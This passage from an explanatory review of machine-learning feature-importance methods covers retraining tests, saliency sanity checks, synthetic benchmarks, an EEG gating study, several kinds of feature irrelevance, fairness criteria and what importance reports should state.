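Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the highest-scored features, remove the rest and retrain. This no longer penalises the correct ranking in the thermometer example, but a ranking that wrongly puts x₂ first scores just as well when only one feature is kept. They also propose retraining only the last layer of the original network, which is about 100 times faster and stays closer to the model under study. *F-Fidelity* (2024) fine-tunes a copy of the model on randomly masked inputs, so that inputs with missing features are no longer outside its training data, and runs a deletion test on the copy. Last-layer retraining and F-Fidelity both measure something between model importance and refit importance.

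An attribution map can get a better ROAR score without containing more information about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps before running the test. Blurring uses neither the model nor the data, so it can't add information about either. Yet it improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three image datasets, although some of the differences were small. This is probably because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information. When a map is blurred, the test removes larger connected areas, whose content is harder to infer from the pixels that remain. On photographs of birds, retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when half the pixels were removed at random, but 28% when the removed half was a single random rectangle. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) warns that tests that delete pixels without retraining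 can also reward the shape of the removed region rather than its content.

### Randomising the weights or the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test that doesn't need a right answer. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the new attribution maps with the original. A map that stays the same can't describe what the network learned. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its maps with those from a network trained on the true labels.

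Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from the gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided BackProp, which discards negative gradients during backpropagation, failed. Its maps hardly changed when the weights were randomised, and they resembled the output of an edge detector. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers had randomised many layers, but the rank correlation between the old and new signed scores fell to zero almost immediately.

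A map only has to depend on the weights to pass the weight test. A method that used the weights to seed a random number generator would pass, so the test can reveal that a method is useless, but passing it doesn't show that a method is good. The test is also appropriate only if the map is meant to describe the model. A perfect list of population importances would fail it because the list doesn't depend on any network, but would pass the label test because shuffled labels leave nothing to predict and every importance falls to zero.

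The results also depend on the images. Integrated gradients with a black baseline always give black pixels a score of zero, so the maps for two very different networks can share a large blank background. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the weight test on composite images, such as a digit next to a shape, where only one of the two objects determined the label. Guided BackProp passed because it highlighted the object that determined the label for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for one with random weights.

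### Planting the answer in the data

Artificial data come with a known answer, but it usually describes the population rather than the model. In the XAI-TRIS images that Gjølbye and colleagues used, the pixels of the block figures count as important. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) uses the same definition to test whether removing correlations between pixels helps attribution methods ignore suppressors. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) chooses which inputs determine a series' future values and presents recovering those inputs as evidence of faithfulness.

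This approach avoids strange inputs because it deletes nothing. But a model may ignore a planted feature, and a method that correctly gives that feature a score of zero then loses points. Wilming and colleagues allowed for this by adding a second score to their benchmark, which measures the share of the most highly scored pixels that are informative and barely penalises a method for leaving informative pixels out. A method still loses points for reporting a suppressor that the model uses.

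Two benchmarks from 2026 treat the data and the model separately. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) runs each test twice, once with the true function as the model and once with a forest, boosted trees or a neural network fitted to noisy samples. Any error in the first run comes from the attribution method, while the errors in the second also include the fitted model's differences from the true function.

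Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, define the right answer by the model's behaviour, which they measure by intervention. They tested nine methods on silhouettes of artificial birds, on time series made from the birds' outlines, and on tables with three features. For the silhouettes, the true importance of a part such as a wing or beak is the change in the network's output when that part is removed. The test works even on a weak model, because the right answer describes what the model does, not what it should do.

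On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match with the truth, the best method scored only 0.38 on the silhouettes. On the tables, plain gradients scored 0.98, integrated gradients 0.64 and LIME 0.56. The definition of the truth largely explains the gradients' success. Each feature had levels 0.01 apart, and its true importance was defined as the change in output when it fell by one level, which is almost exactly 0.01 times the gradient. Integrated gradients measured the change from a baseline of 0, so their lower score doesn't show that they misdescribed the network.

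### Learned gates and retraining in an EEG model

Some networks have gates that multiply each feature by a weight between 0 and 1, learned during training. Researchers often take a large weight to mean that the feature is important. Deshmukh, Brenner and colleagues (2026), in *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG*, compared such weights with the results of retraining.

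The data were simulated EEG, the electrical activity that electrodes on the scalp record. The simulator has four unknown physiological parameters, such as the strength of the connections between groups of neurons. A network estimated them from seven summary features of the signal at five electrodes. A small additional network took all seven features as input and gave each one a weight. In the sigmoid version, the weights were independent of each other, and in the softmax version they had to add up to 1. A feature's gate score was its weight times its absolute standardised value, averaged over the test cases.

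For comparison, the researchers removed one feature at a time, retrained the model from scratch, and recorded the fall in R², averaged over the four parameters. They repeated everything with nine random seeds, for 90 training runs in total.

| Feature | Fall in R² after retraining without it | Sigmoid gate score | Softmax gate score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total signal power | 0.210 | 0.343 | 0.094 |
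| Kurtosis | 0.042 | 0.349 | 0.087 |
| Skewness | 0.041 | 0.451 | 0.123 |
| Hjorth complexity | 0.041 | 0.471 | 0.124 |
| Hjorth mobility | 0.031 | 0.595 | 0.126 |
| Dominant frequency | 0.012 | 0.594 | 0.132 |
| Spectral slope | 0.002 | 0.443 | 0.124 |

The average rank correlation between the gate scores and the retraining results was −0.607 for the sigmoid gate and −0.556 for the softmax gate. Both had a p-value of 0.0039, the smallest possible with nine seeds, so the correlation was negative for every seed. It stayed negative when the researchers left out any one feature. With the gate weights alone, it weakened to −0.298 and −0.214. Poor predictions don't explain the result, since R² was 0.791 without a gate, 0.792 with the sigmoid gate and 0.761 with the softmax gate.

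Deshmukh and colleagues conclude that the gate was not faithful. They call retraining the gold standard because, they say, it measures each feature's causal contribution. But retraining measures the effect of withholding a feature from training, while the gate belongs to a network trained on all seven features. The 90 runs also include only one set of retrained networks per seed, presumably without gates, so both gates were compared with the same retraining results, which came from other networks.

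Some of the disagreement could therefore arise because the methods measure different things. Dominant frequency, Hjorth mobility and spectral slope all describe how the signal's power is spread over fast and slow oscillations. A network could rely heavily on one of them, while a new network trained without it could perform almost as well using the other two. Total signal power is the only feature of the seven that would change if every voltage doubled, so the others can't easily replace it. High gate scores for the frequency features and small losses in performance after retraining could both be correct.

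The low score for total signal power is harder to defend. Networks trained without this feature reached an R² of about 0.58, so a gated network with an R² of 0.79 almost certainly used it. The score could be low because the network relied even more on the other six features, but the gate's design is a simpler explanation. If the gate multiplies a feature by 0.1 and the next layer by 10, the output is the same as if both had multiplied it by 1, but the gate score is ten times smaller. Total signal power can also affect the output by changing the other features' weights, and its own gate score doesn't include that effect. The score is therefore probably too low, but the negative correlation alone doesn't prove it.

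Shuffling features in the trained gated networks would show, without further training, whether the gate scores reflect what those networks use. For each network, the researchers could shuffle one feature at a time among the 250 test simulations, at all five electrodes together and before it reaches the gate, then record the fall in R² and the change in the estimated parameters. If the resulting ranking matched the gate scores, the scores would be accurate for that network, and retraining would have measured something else. If it matched the retraining results instead, the gate scores would be inaccurate. Retraining without all three frequency features at once would test the redundancy explanation, which predicts a much larger loss than the three separate losses combined.

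## Whether two categories are enough

The gate scores and retraining scores for the EEG features may have disagreed because they measured different quantities. Disagreements between importance scores are common. Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Researchers draw different conclusions from these disagreements.

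*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) argues that methods with such different results can't all be formal versions of the same idea, and that many of them have no clear interpretation. The first claim is right, but the second doesn't follow from the disagreement, because a gradient and a retraining score have definite but different meanings. The obvious remedy is to label each score with its estimand. Sarpong and Commey suggest that before treating a disagreement between two methods as real, one should check that both explain the same output in terms of the same features, then compare their value functions and baselines, and then measure their approximation errors.

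Haufe and colleagues want a restriction as well as a label for the kind of importance being measured. Their association property would limit importance to features related to the outcome. A third position is that scores computed from a model can be evidence about the world, but only under stated conditions.

### From a model to the world

Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, separate two goals. An auditor distrusts the model and checks it against known facts or rules, while a scientist wants to learn from a model that has already passed such checks. They propose five steps for the scientist, and illustrate them with a researcher who wants to know how students' mathematics grades relate to their Portuguese grades:

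1. State the question as a property of the population. Here it is the average mathematics grade among students with a given Portuguese grade.
2. Check that the oracle predictor could answer the question, given enough knowledge of how the features are distributed. It could, by averaging its predictions over all students with that Portuguese grade.
3. Define the same calculation for a trained model, and make sure that a small error in the model causes only a small error in the answer.
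4. Estimate the answer from a sample.
5. Estimate the uncertainty that comes from the sample and from the model's distance from the oracle.

The calculation in this example is an M-plot. Permutation importance fails the third step when features are copies of each other. The thermometer models f = x₁ and f = x₂ agree on every case in the population, so the distance between them is zero. But shuffling the first column gives a score of 2 for the first model and 0 for the second.

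The fifth step has a weak point, because an interval that covers both kinds of error is valid only if the learner equals the oracle on average over all possible training sets. Freiesleben and colleagues call this assumption strong and untestable. When it fails, intervals can miss the population value, as all 200 did for the weak forest in Zhao and Williamson's simulation.

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) works out what a non-zero score proves about the population. The table gives its main results for exact scores, without sampling error.

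| Non-zero score | Condition | What follows about the feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permutation importance | Among cases with the same outcome, the feature is independent of the other features | Marginally relevant |
| Conditional permutation importance | None | Conditionally relevant |
| Gain from training on the feature alone | The model is the oracle | Marginally relevant |
| Loss from retraining without the feature | Both models are oracles | Conditionally relevant |
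| SAGE value as defined | The model is the oracle | Relevant given at least one subset of the other features |

The second row holds for any model, however inaccurate. If a feature has no conditional relevance, a realistic replacement is just as good as the original, so the error can't change. The error also can't change if the model doesn't use the feature. A non-zero conditional permutation score therefore supports both the claim that the feature is conditionally relevant in the population and the claim that the model uses it.

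A score of zero proves that a feature is irrelevant only if the model gives the true probabilities and the analyst scores the model by cross-entropy. Permutation importance also requires further independence conditions. Under squared error, for example, a feature that affects only the spread of the outcome scores zero.

One of Ewald and colleagues' experiments shows why permutation importance needs its condition. Two features were near copies of each other and unrelated to the outcome, but the fitted regression included the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂. The two parts nearly cancel on real cases. Shuffling x₁ breaks the cancellation and adds about 2 × 0.36² = 0.26 to the squared error, compared with a test error of 0.01 before shuffling.

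They are less careful with real data. For 731 days of bicycle rentals, they conclude from retraining scores that at least six features, including temperature and wind speed, are conditionally relevant. Their condition for this conclusion requires oracles, but they used a random forest with default settings and an R² of 0.90. By the gap formula, a feature that adds nothing can get a non-zero score when the learner is imperfect.

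### Is importance always an artefact?

De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, reject the whole attempt for models that guide institutional decisions. Their tenth thesis is that feature importance is "an artifact of the algorithm, not a property of the system". They point out that a different algorithm gives a different ranking, and that a ranking describes averages, not the person an official has to decide about.

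This is true of model importance but not of population importance, which is defined without reference to an algorithm. Estimates of population importance may be poor, but that is a separate problem.

Their broader argument, that a model in use changes the system it describes, is stronger. Suppose missed appointments predict which patients will drop out of HIV care, and a clinic starts phoning everyone who misses one. If the calls work, missed appointments stop predicting dropout, and the importance measured last year no longer holds. This is a reason to name the population and the date when reporting importance. De Unánue and Sobrino exempt scientific uses where the data are stable and unaffected by the predictions, such as classifying astronomical objects.

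### Five kinds of irrelevance

Raskutti and colleagues ask what it means for a feature to have no importance. They call each answer a null importance and define five main kinds.

| Kind | The feature is irrelevant if | What decides this |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functional | Changing it never changes the output of f | The function |
| Marginal | It is statistically independent of the outcome | The population |
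| Conditional | It adds no information about the outcome once all the other features are known | The population |
| Risk-based | Removing it doesn't raise the lowest expected loss that a chosen class of models can reach | The population, the loss and the class |
| Causal | Setting it to different values doesn't change the distribution of the outcome | Causes in the world |

Functional relevance belongs to the model, and marginal and conditional relevance belong to the population. Risk-based and causal relevance are harder to classify as intrinsic or extrinsic. Risk-based relevance is population importance if the model class contains every function. If the class contains only linear models, it measures how much worse linear regression would predict without the feature, given unlimited data. Raskutti and colleagues define LOCO this way, using the best model in the class, whereas Zhao and Williamson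 have a fitted learner in mind and call LOCO extrinsic. Causal relevance is a fact about the world, but knowing the population's full distribution may not be enough to determine it.

### When the five agree

Raskutti and colleagues prove four lemmas about when one kind of irrelevance implies another.

Functional and conditional irrelevance coincide if the outcome equals f(x) exactly, f is smooth enough, and each feature can still vary over a range when the others are fixed. The last condition excludes the two thermometers. The first is stricter than necessary, since the result would still hold with independent noise added to the outcome. But f must be the true function, so the lemma doesn't apply to a trained model that merely predicts well. The proof also replaces "f doesn't depend on the feature" with "the derivative is zero", which works only if the feature's range has no gaps. If X₁ always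 lies between −2 and −1 or between 1 and 2, the sign of x₁ has zero derivative at every possible value but still depends on x₁.

Risk-based and conditional irrelevance coincide if the class of models contains the true probabilities, both with and without the feature, and only the true probabilities minimise the loss. Cross-entropy meets the second condition, but squared error doesn't, because any model that predicts the correct average minimises it.

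Marginal and causal irrelevance coincide in a randomised experiment if the experimenter assigns the feature's value by chance, every value of interest occurs, and each person has the outcome that setting their assigned value would produce.

Under the fourth lemma, a feature that is independent of all the others and conditionally irrelevant is also marginally irrelevant. The reverse is false, and Raskutti and colleagues use the two coins as a counterexample in their proof. A separate example of theirs, meant to show the same thing, doesn't work. In it, Y = X₁, and X₂ is X₁ scrambled by a coin flip. X₂ is marginally irrelevant, as they state, but it is also conditionally irrelevant, because X₁ already determines Y.

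Most methods also guarantee only one direction. The table restates their classification of ten methods and adds the condition under which a zero Shapley value of the loss implies irrelevance. The knockoffs in the last row are artificial features that imitate the correlations of the real ones but have no link of their own to the outcome.

| Method | Kind of irrelevance targeted | Does irrelevance imply a score of zero? | Does a score of zero imply irrelevance? |
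| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation with the outcome | Marginal | Yes | No, it misses curves |
| Mutual information with the outcome | Marginal | Yes | Yes |
| Lowest loss with and without the feature | Risk-based | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley value of the loss | Risk-based | No | Yes, if each subset has its own oracle |
| MinShap | Conditional, measured by risk | Yes | Only if a feature that adds nothing to one set adds nothing to larger ones |
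| Saliency map | Functional, near one input | Yes | No |
| Integrated gradients | Functional, along a path | Yes | No, gradients can cancel |
| Partial dependence | Average effect on the output | Yes | Yes, but the function may still use the feature |
| Decrease in impurity in decision trees | Unclear | No | No |
| Knockoffs | Conditional | Limits the expected share of false discoveries | No |

### Ten artificial datasets

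To see how much the choice matters, Raskutti and colleagues built ten kinds of artificial data, each with six structured features and 12 noise features. They generated seven datasets of each kind with 50, 500 and 5,000 cases. They applied most of the methods to the true function so that training errors wouldn't affect the comparison. Methods based on loss used gradient boosting, except in D9, where they allowed only linear models. They then computed how much of each method's total importance went to features that were irrelevant under each definition.

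| Data | What the outcome depends on | Features in question | Listed as irrelevant | Listed as relevant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D1, D2, D3 | A sum of features, of squares, or of products of pairs | All six | None | All kinds |
| D4 | Whether the signs in each pair match | All six | Marginal | All others |
| D5 | One feature of each correlated pair | The other one | All others | Marginal |
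| D6 | Hidden variables that the features imitate | All six | Causal | All others |
| D7 | The last feature in each of two chains | The earlier ones | Conditional, risk-based, functional | Marginal, causal |
| D8 | The average of two near copies | The second copy | Conditional, risk-based, causal | Marginal, functional |
| D9 | The square of a feature | A noisy copy of the square | Conditional, functional, causal | Marginal, risk-based |
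| D10 | One feature for the mean, one for the spread | The one for the spread | Risk-based, functional | Marginal, conditional, causal |

Two of these entries conflict with the definitions. In D4, setting one feature's sign leaves the outcome's distribution unchanged, because the other sign is random. The features are therefore causally irrelevant by Raskutti and colleagues' definition, and their lemma on randomisation implies the same. But flipping a sign always changes the outcome, which makes the features causally relevant in the everyday sense, so the definition probably needs to change rather than the entries.

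The other conflict is in D8, where X₂ = X₁ + δε, ε is standard normal noise, and each pair contributes 3(x₁ + x₂)/2 to the outcome. Without X₂, the best guess for its value is x₁, which leaves an error of 1.5δε in the predicted outcome. The population importance of X₂ is the variance of that error, 2.25δ². This approaches zero as the copies become exact but is positive for any δ above zero, so X₂ is not quite irrelevant in the conditional or risk-based sense. If the formula describes how the outcome arises, X₂ isn't causally irrelevant either, because raising it alone by 1 raises the outcome by 1.5.

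The next table shows results for one pair from D5, D8 and D9, where the noise in the second feature has a standard deviation of 0.1. In D5, the pair contributes 3x₁. In D9, X₁ is uniform between −1 and 1, and the pair contributes 3(x₁² − 1/3). The table's values are in units of squared error.

| Feature | Variance it explains alone | Population importance | Loss for the best linear model | Permutation importance in the true function |
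| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D5, X₁ | 9.0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 18 |
| D5, correlated proxy | 8.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D8, X₁ | 9.0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 4.5 |
| D8, near copy | 9.0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 4.5 |
| D9, X₁ | 0.80 | At most 0.08 | 0 | 1.6 |
| D9, noisy square | At least 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 | 0 |

In the experiments on D5, correlation gave importance to the proxies, and the lasso and knockoffs mostly didn't. MinShap gave zero to every feature, including the three that determine the outcome. Each of those three adds so little beyond its proxy that sampling error hides the contribution, and MinShap lowers the score further by taking the smallest of many noisy estimates.

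On D8, integrated gradients and permutation importance ranked both copies highly, but LOCO scored all six structured features about as low as pure noise. Someone relying on LOCO could conclude that the dataset contained nothing useful, although removing both members of a pair would raise the expected squared error by 9.

In D9, considering only linear models reverses the answer, much as it did in the retraining examples, so the lasso gave importance to the noisy squares. Raskutti and colleagues list those squares as relevant in the risk-based sense, but they don't add that the features that determine the outcome are irrelevant in that sense.

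These experiments also show a limit of defining importance by when it is zero. In D8, whether the copies count as relevant depends on whether δ is exactly zero, but a researcher would treat δ = 0 and δ = 0.001 alike. Real features are rarely exactly irrelevant, so a score's size and units matter as well as the kind of zero.

### A cancer dataset

Raskutti and colleagues also compared twelve methods on 461 breast tumours from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public research collection. They trained a random forest to tell 362 ductal tumours from 99 lobular ones using 300 measurements of gene activity, small regulatory RNA molecules and proteins. They rescaled each method's scores to add up to 1.

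MinShap again gave every feature zero importance, which is unsurprising because a typical feature's strongest correlation with another was 0.72. The other eleven methods differed mainly in how widely they spread importance, which accounted for 80% of the variation. Correlation and the loss-based methods spread it over many features, and Raskutti and colleagues suggest this may be because most features carry some predictive information. For the loss-based methods, noise is an equally good explanation. The test set had only about 138 tumours, and the rescaling used absolute values, so random errors in either direction counted as importance.

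The second largest difference, which accounted for 14% of the variation, was between methods that measure conditional relevance and those that measure functional relevance. The forest's predicted probability changes steeply with the protein beta-catenin, and integrated gradients gave it a high score, but knockoffs gave no evidence that it adds information beyond the other features. For one regulatory RNA molecule, the lasso and knockoffs gave high scores although the forest's average prediction hardly changed with it. The protein E-cadherin got modest scores from both kinds of method. Pathologists use the loss of E-cadherin to recognise lobular tumours, and beta-catenin binds to it in the cell, so the two measurements probably carry some of the same information.

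Some of these differences come from what the methods examined rather than how they define importance. Integrated gradients described the random forest, the loss-based methods used a separate boosted-tree model, and knockoffs and the lasso worked from the data. Two methods with the same target could have disagreed only because they examined different models.

It can also be unclear which feature the question is about. Some models predict how a cell's gene activity will change after researchers suppress a particular gene. Suppressing almost any gene disturbs a cell, so a model can look successful by learning this shared response and nothing about individual genes. Raskutti and colleagues express this as two tests. The first is whether the prediction depends on the cell having been disturbed at all. The second is whether, among disturbed cells, it depends on which gene the researchers suppressed.

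### A protected attribute can be irrelevant in several ways

The choice between kinds of irrelevance matters for fairness because different criteria require different kinds. Demographic parity requires the protected attribute to be marginally irrelevant to the model's output, and counterfactual fairness requires it to be causally irrelevant. Equalised odds requires the output to be independent of the attribute among people with the same true outcome. Raskutti and colleagues classify this as conditional irrelevance, but it differs from the conditional irrelevance in their list of five, which conditions on the other features instead of the outcome.

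Suppose a bank serves two groups of equal size, and applicants repay if and only if their income exceeds a fixed level. In group A, 80% of applicants repay, and in group B, 60% do. One model approves everyone above that level. Another approves the 70% of each group with the highest incomes.

| Criterion | Approve everyone who will repay | Approve the top 70% of each group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group membership is absent from the formula | Met | Not met |
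| Demographic parity | Not met: approves 80% of A and 60% of B | Met |
| Equalised odds | Met | Not met: approves 87.5% of those who repay in A and 100% in B |
| Counterfactual fairness, if membership itself lowers income but keeps each person's rank | Not met | Met |
| Counterfactual fairness, if B's members mostly live in a poorer region and membership has no effect | Met | Not met |

The last two rows have the same data and models but opposite results, because group B earns less for a different reason in each. No attribution method can determine that reason from the model and a table of applicants. The fourth row also shows that a model can use the attribute and still satisfy a criterion that requires the attribute to be irrelevant.

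A useful model also cannot satisfy every criterion. Let T be the share of repayers a model approves and F the share of defaulters it approves. Equalised odds requires T and F to be the same in both groups. If 80% of one group and 60% of the other repay, demographic parity then requires 0.8T + 0.2F = 0.6T + 0.4F. This means T = F, so the model approves defaulters as often as repayers.

Under another criterion, proxy fairness, an input fails if it carries information about the protected attribute beyond what the other inputs carry. This criterion has the same weakness as population importance for single features. If an application form records the postcode twice, neither entry adds information to the other, so both pass even if the postcode reveals the attribute perfectly.

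### A grid for deep networks

Two categories are a good first division because a claim about a trained network needs different evidence from a claim about a population. But they don't fully specify what a method estimates, which also depends on how the method removes the feature and what it records afterwards. For example, Raskutti and colleagues mention permutation importance among measures of predictive risk, then group it with functional methods in their experiments. It fits both descriptions because it records a loss but keeps the function fixed.

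The grid gives these details for common methods. The last column is the claim that a high score supports if the calculation is accurate.

| Method | Function examined | How it removes the feature | Quantity | Claim supported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saliency map | Trained network at one input | Changes it very slightly | Gradient | A slight change to this pixel would change this output |
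| Integrated gradients | Trained network along a path | Moves all features together from a baseline | Share of the change in output | The pixel contributes this much relative to this baseline and path |
| Ablation | Trained network | Sets it to a baseline | Change in output or error | Replacing this patch with the baseline would change the result |
| LIME | Linear stand-in near one input | Alters features at random | Weight in the stand-in | The output roughly follows this feature near this input |
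| Interventional Shapley value | Trained network | Draws values regardless of the known features | Average change in output | The value entered for this feature affects this output |
| Observational Shapley value | Trained network and distribution of inputs | Draws values that fit the known features | Average change in expected output | Knowing this feature helps to predict the output |
| Pattern | Outputs on real cases | Does not remove it | Slope of the feature on the output | The feature varies with the output in real data |
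| Permutation importance | Trained network | Shuffles it | Rise in error | The network's accuracy depends on this input |
| Conditional permutation importance | Trained network | Draws a realistic replacement | Rise in error | The network uses information that only this feature supplies |
| Retraining | Newly trained networks | Withholds it from training | Refit importance | This training procedure does worse without the feature |
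| Plug-in estimate with a flexible learner | Stand-ins for two oracles | Withholds it from training | Population importance | The best predictions need this feature |
| Probe | Hidden layer | Does not remove it | Accuracy of the probe | The activations contain this information |
| Activation patching | Later layers of the network | Copies activations from another run | Change in output | The later layers respond to this replacement |

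None of these supports the claim that changing the feature in the world would change the outcome. That claim requires an experiment or assumptions about causes.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that divide a single prediction among its features. They do not present it as an agreed standard. Three items define the question: the model and the exact output being explained, what counts as a feature and how the picture was processed, and the baseline. Four define the method: the value function, the path or sampling scheme, the axioms that hold, and the approximation error with random seeds. The last three concern evidence: a sanity check, measures of faithfulness and stability, and the failures known to affect the method in this setting.

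The list would remove much of the ambiguity in published scores. The sample report on a credit model, for instance, specifies interventional Shapley values with 1,000 reference cases and warns that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. But no item requires a report to say whether its claim is about the model or the population, so a reader could still take the sample report as a finding about why borrowers default. The faithfulness item also accepts either a deletion test or ROAR, although a correct description of a model can pass the first and fail the second.

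A report should therefore also state:

- whether the claim concerns the trained model, the training procedure, the population or causes in the world
- which population and period the data come from, and where the authors expect the claim to hold
- which features overlap, and the scores for groups of them
- for a claim about the population, how well several different learners predict, and an interval that remains valid near zero
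- for a claim that a feature is unused, what else could have produced a score of zero

For the invented X-ray example, such a statement might be: "In pooled images from hospitals A and B, the scanner mark adds 0.10 to the best possible AUC. Shuffling the mark lowers this network's AUC by 0.25. At a hospital that assigns patients to scanners at random, the mark has no predictive value, but the network still uses it."
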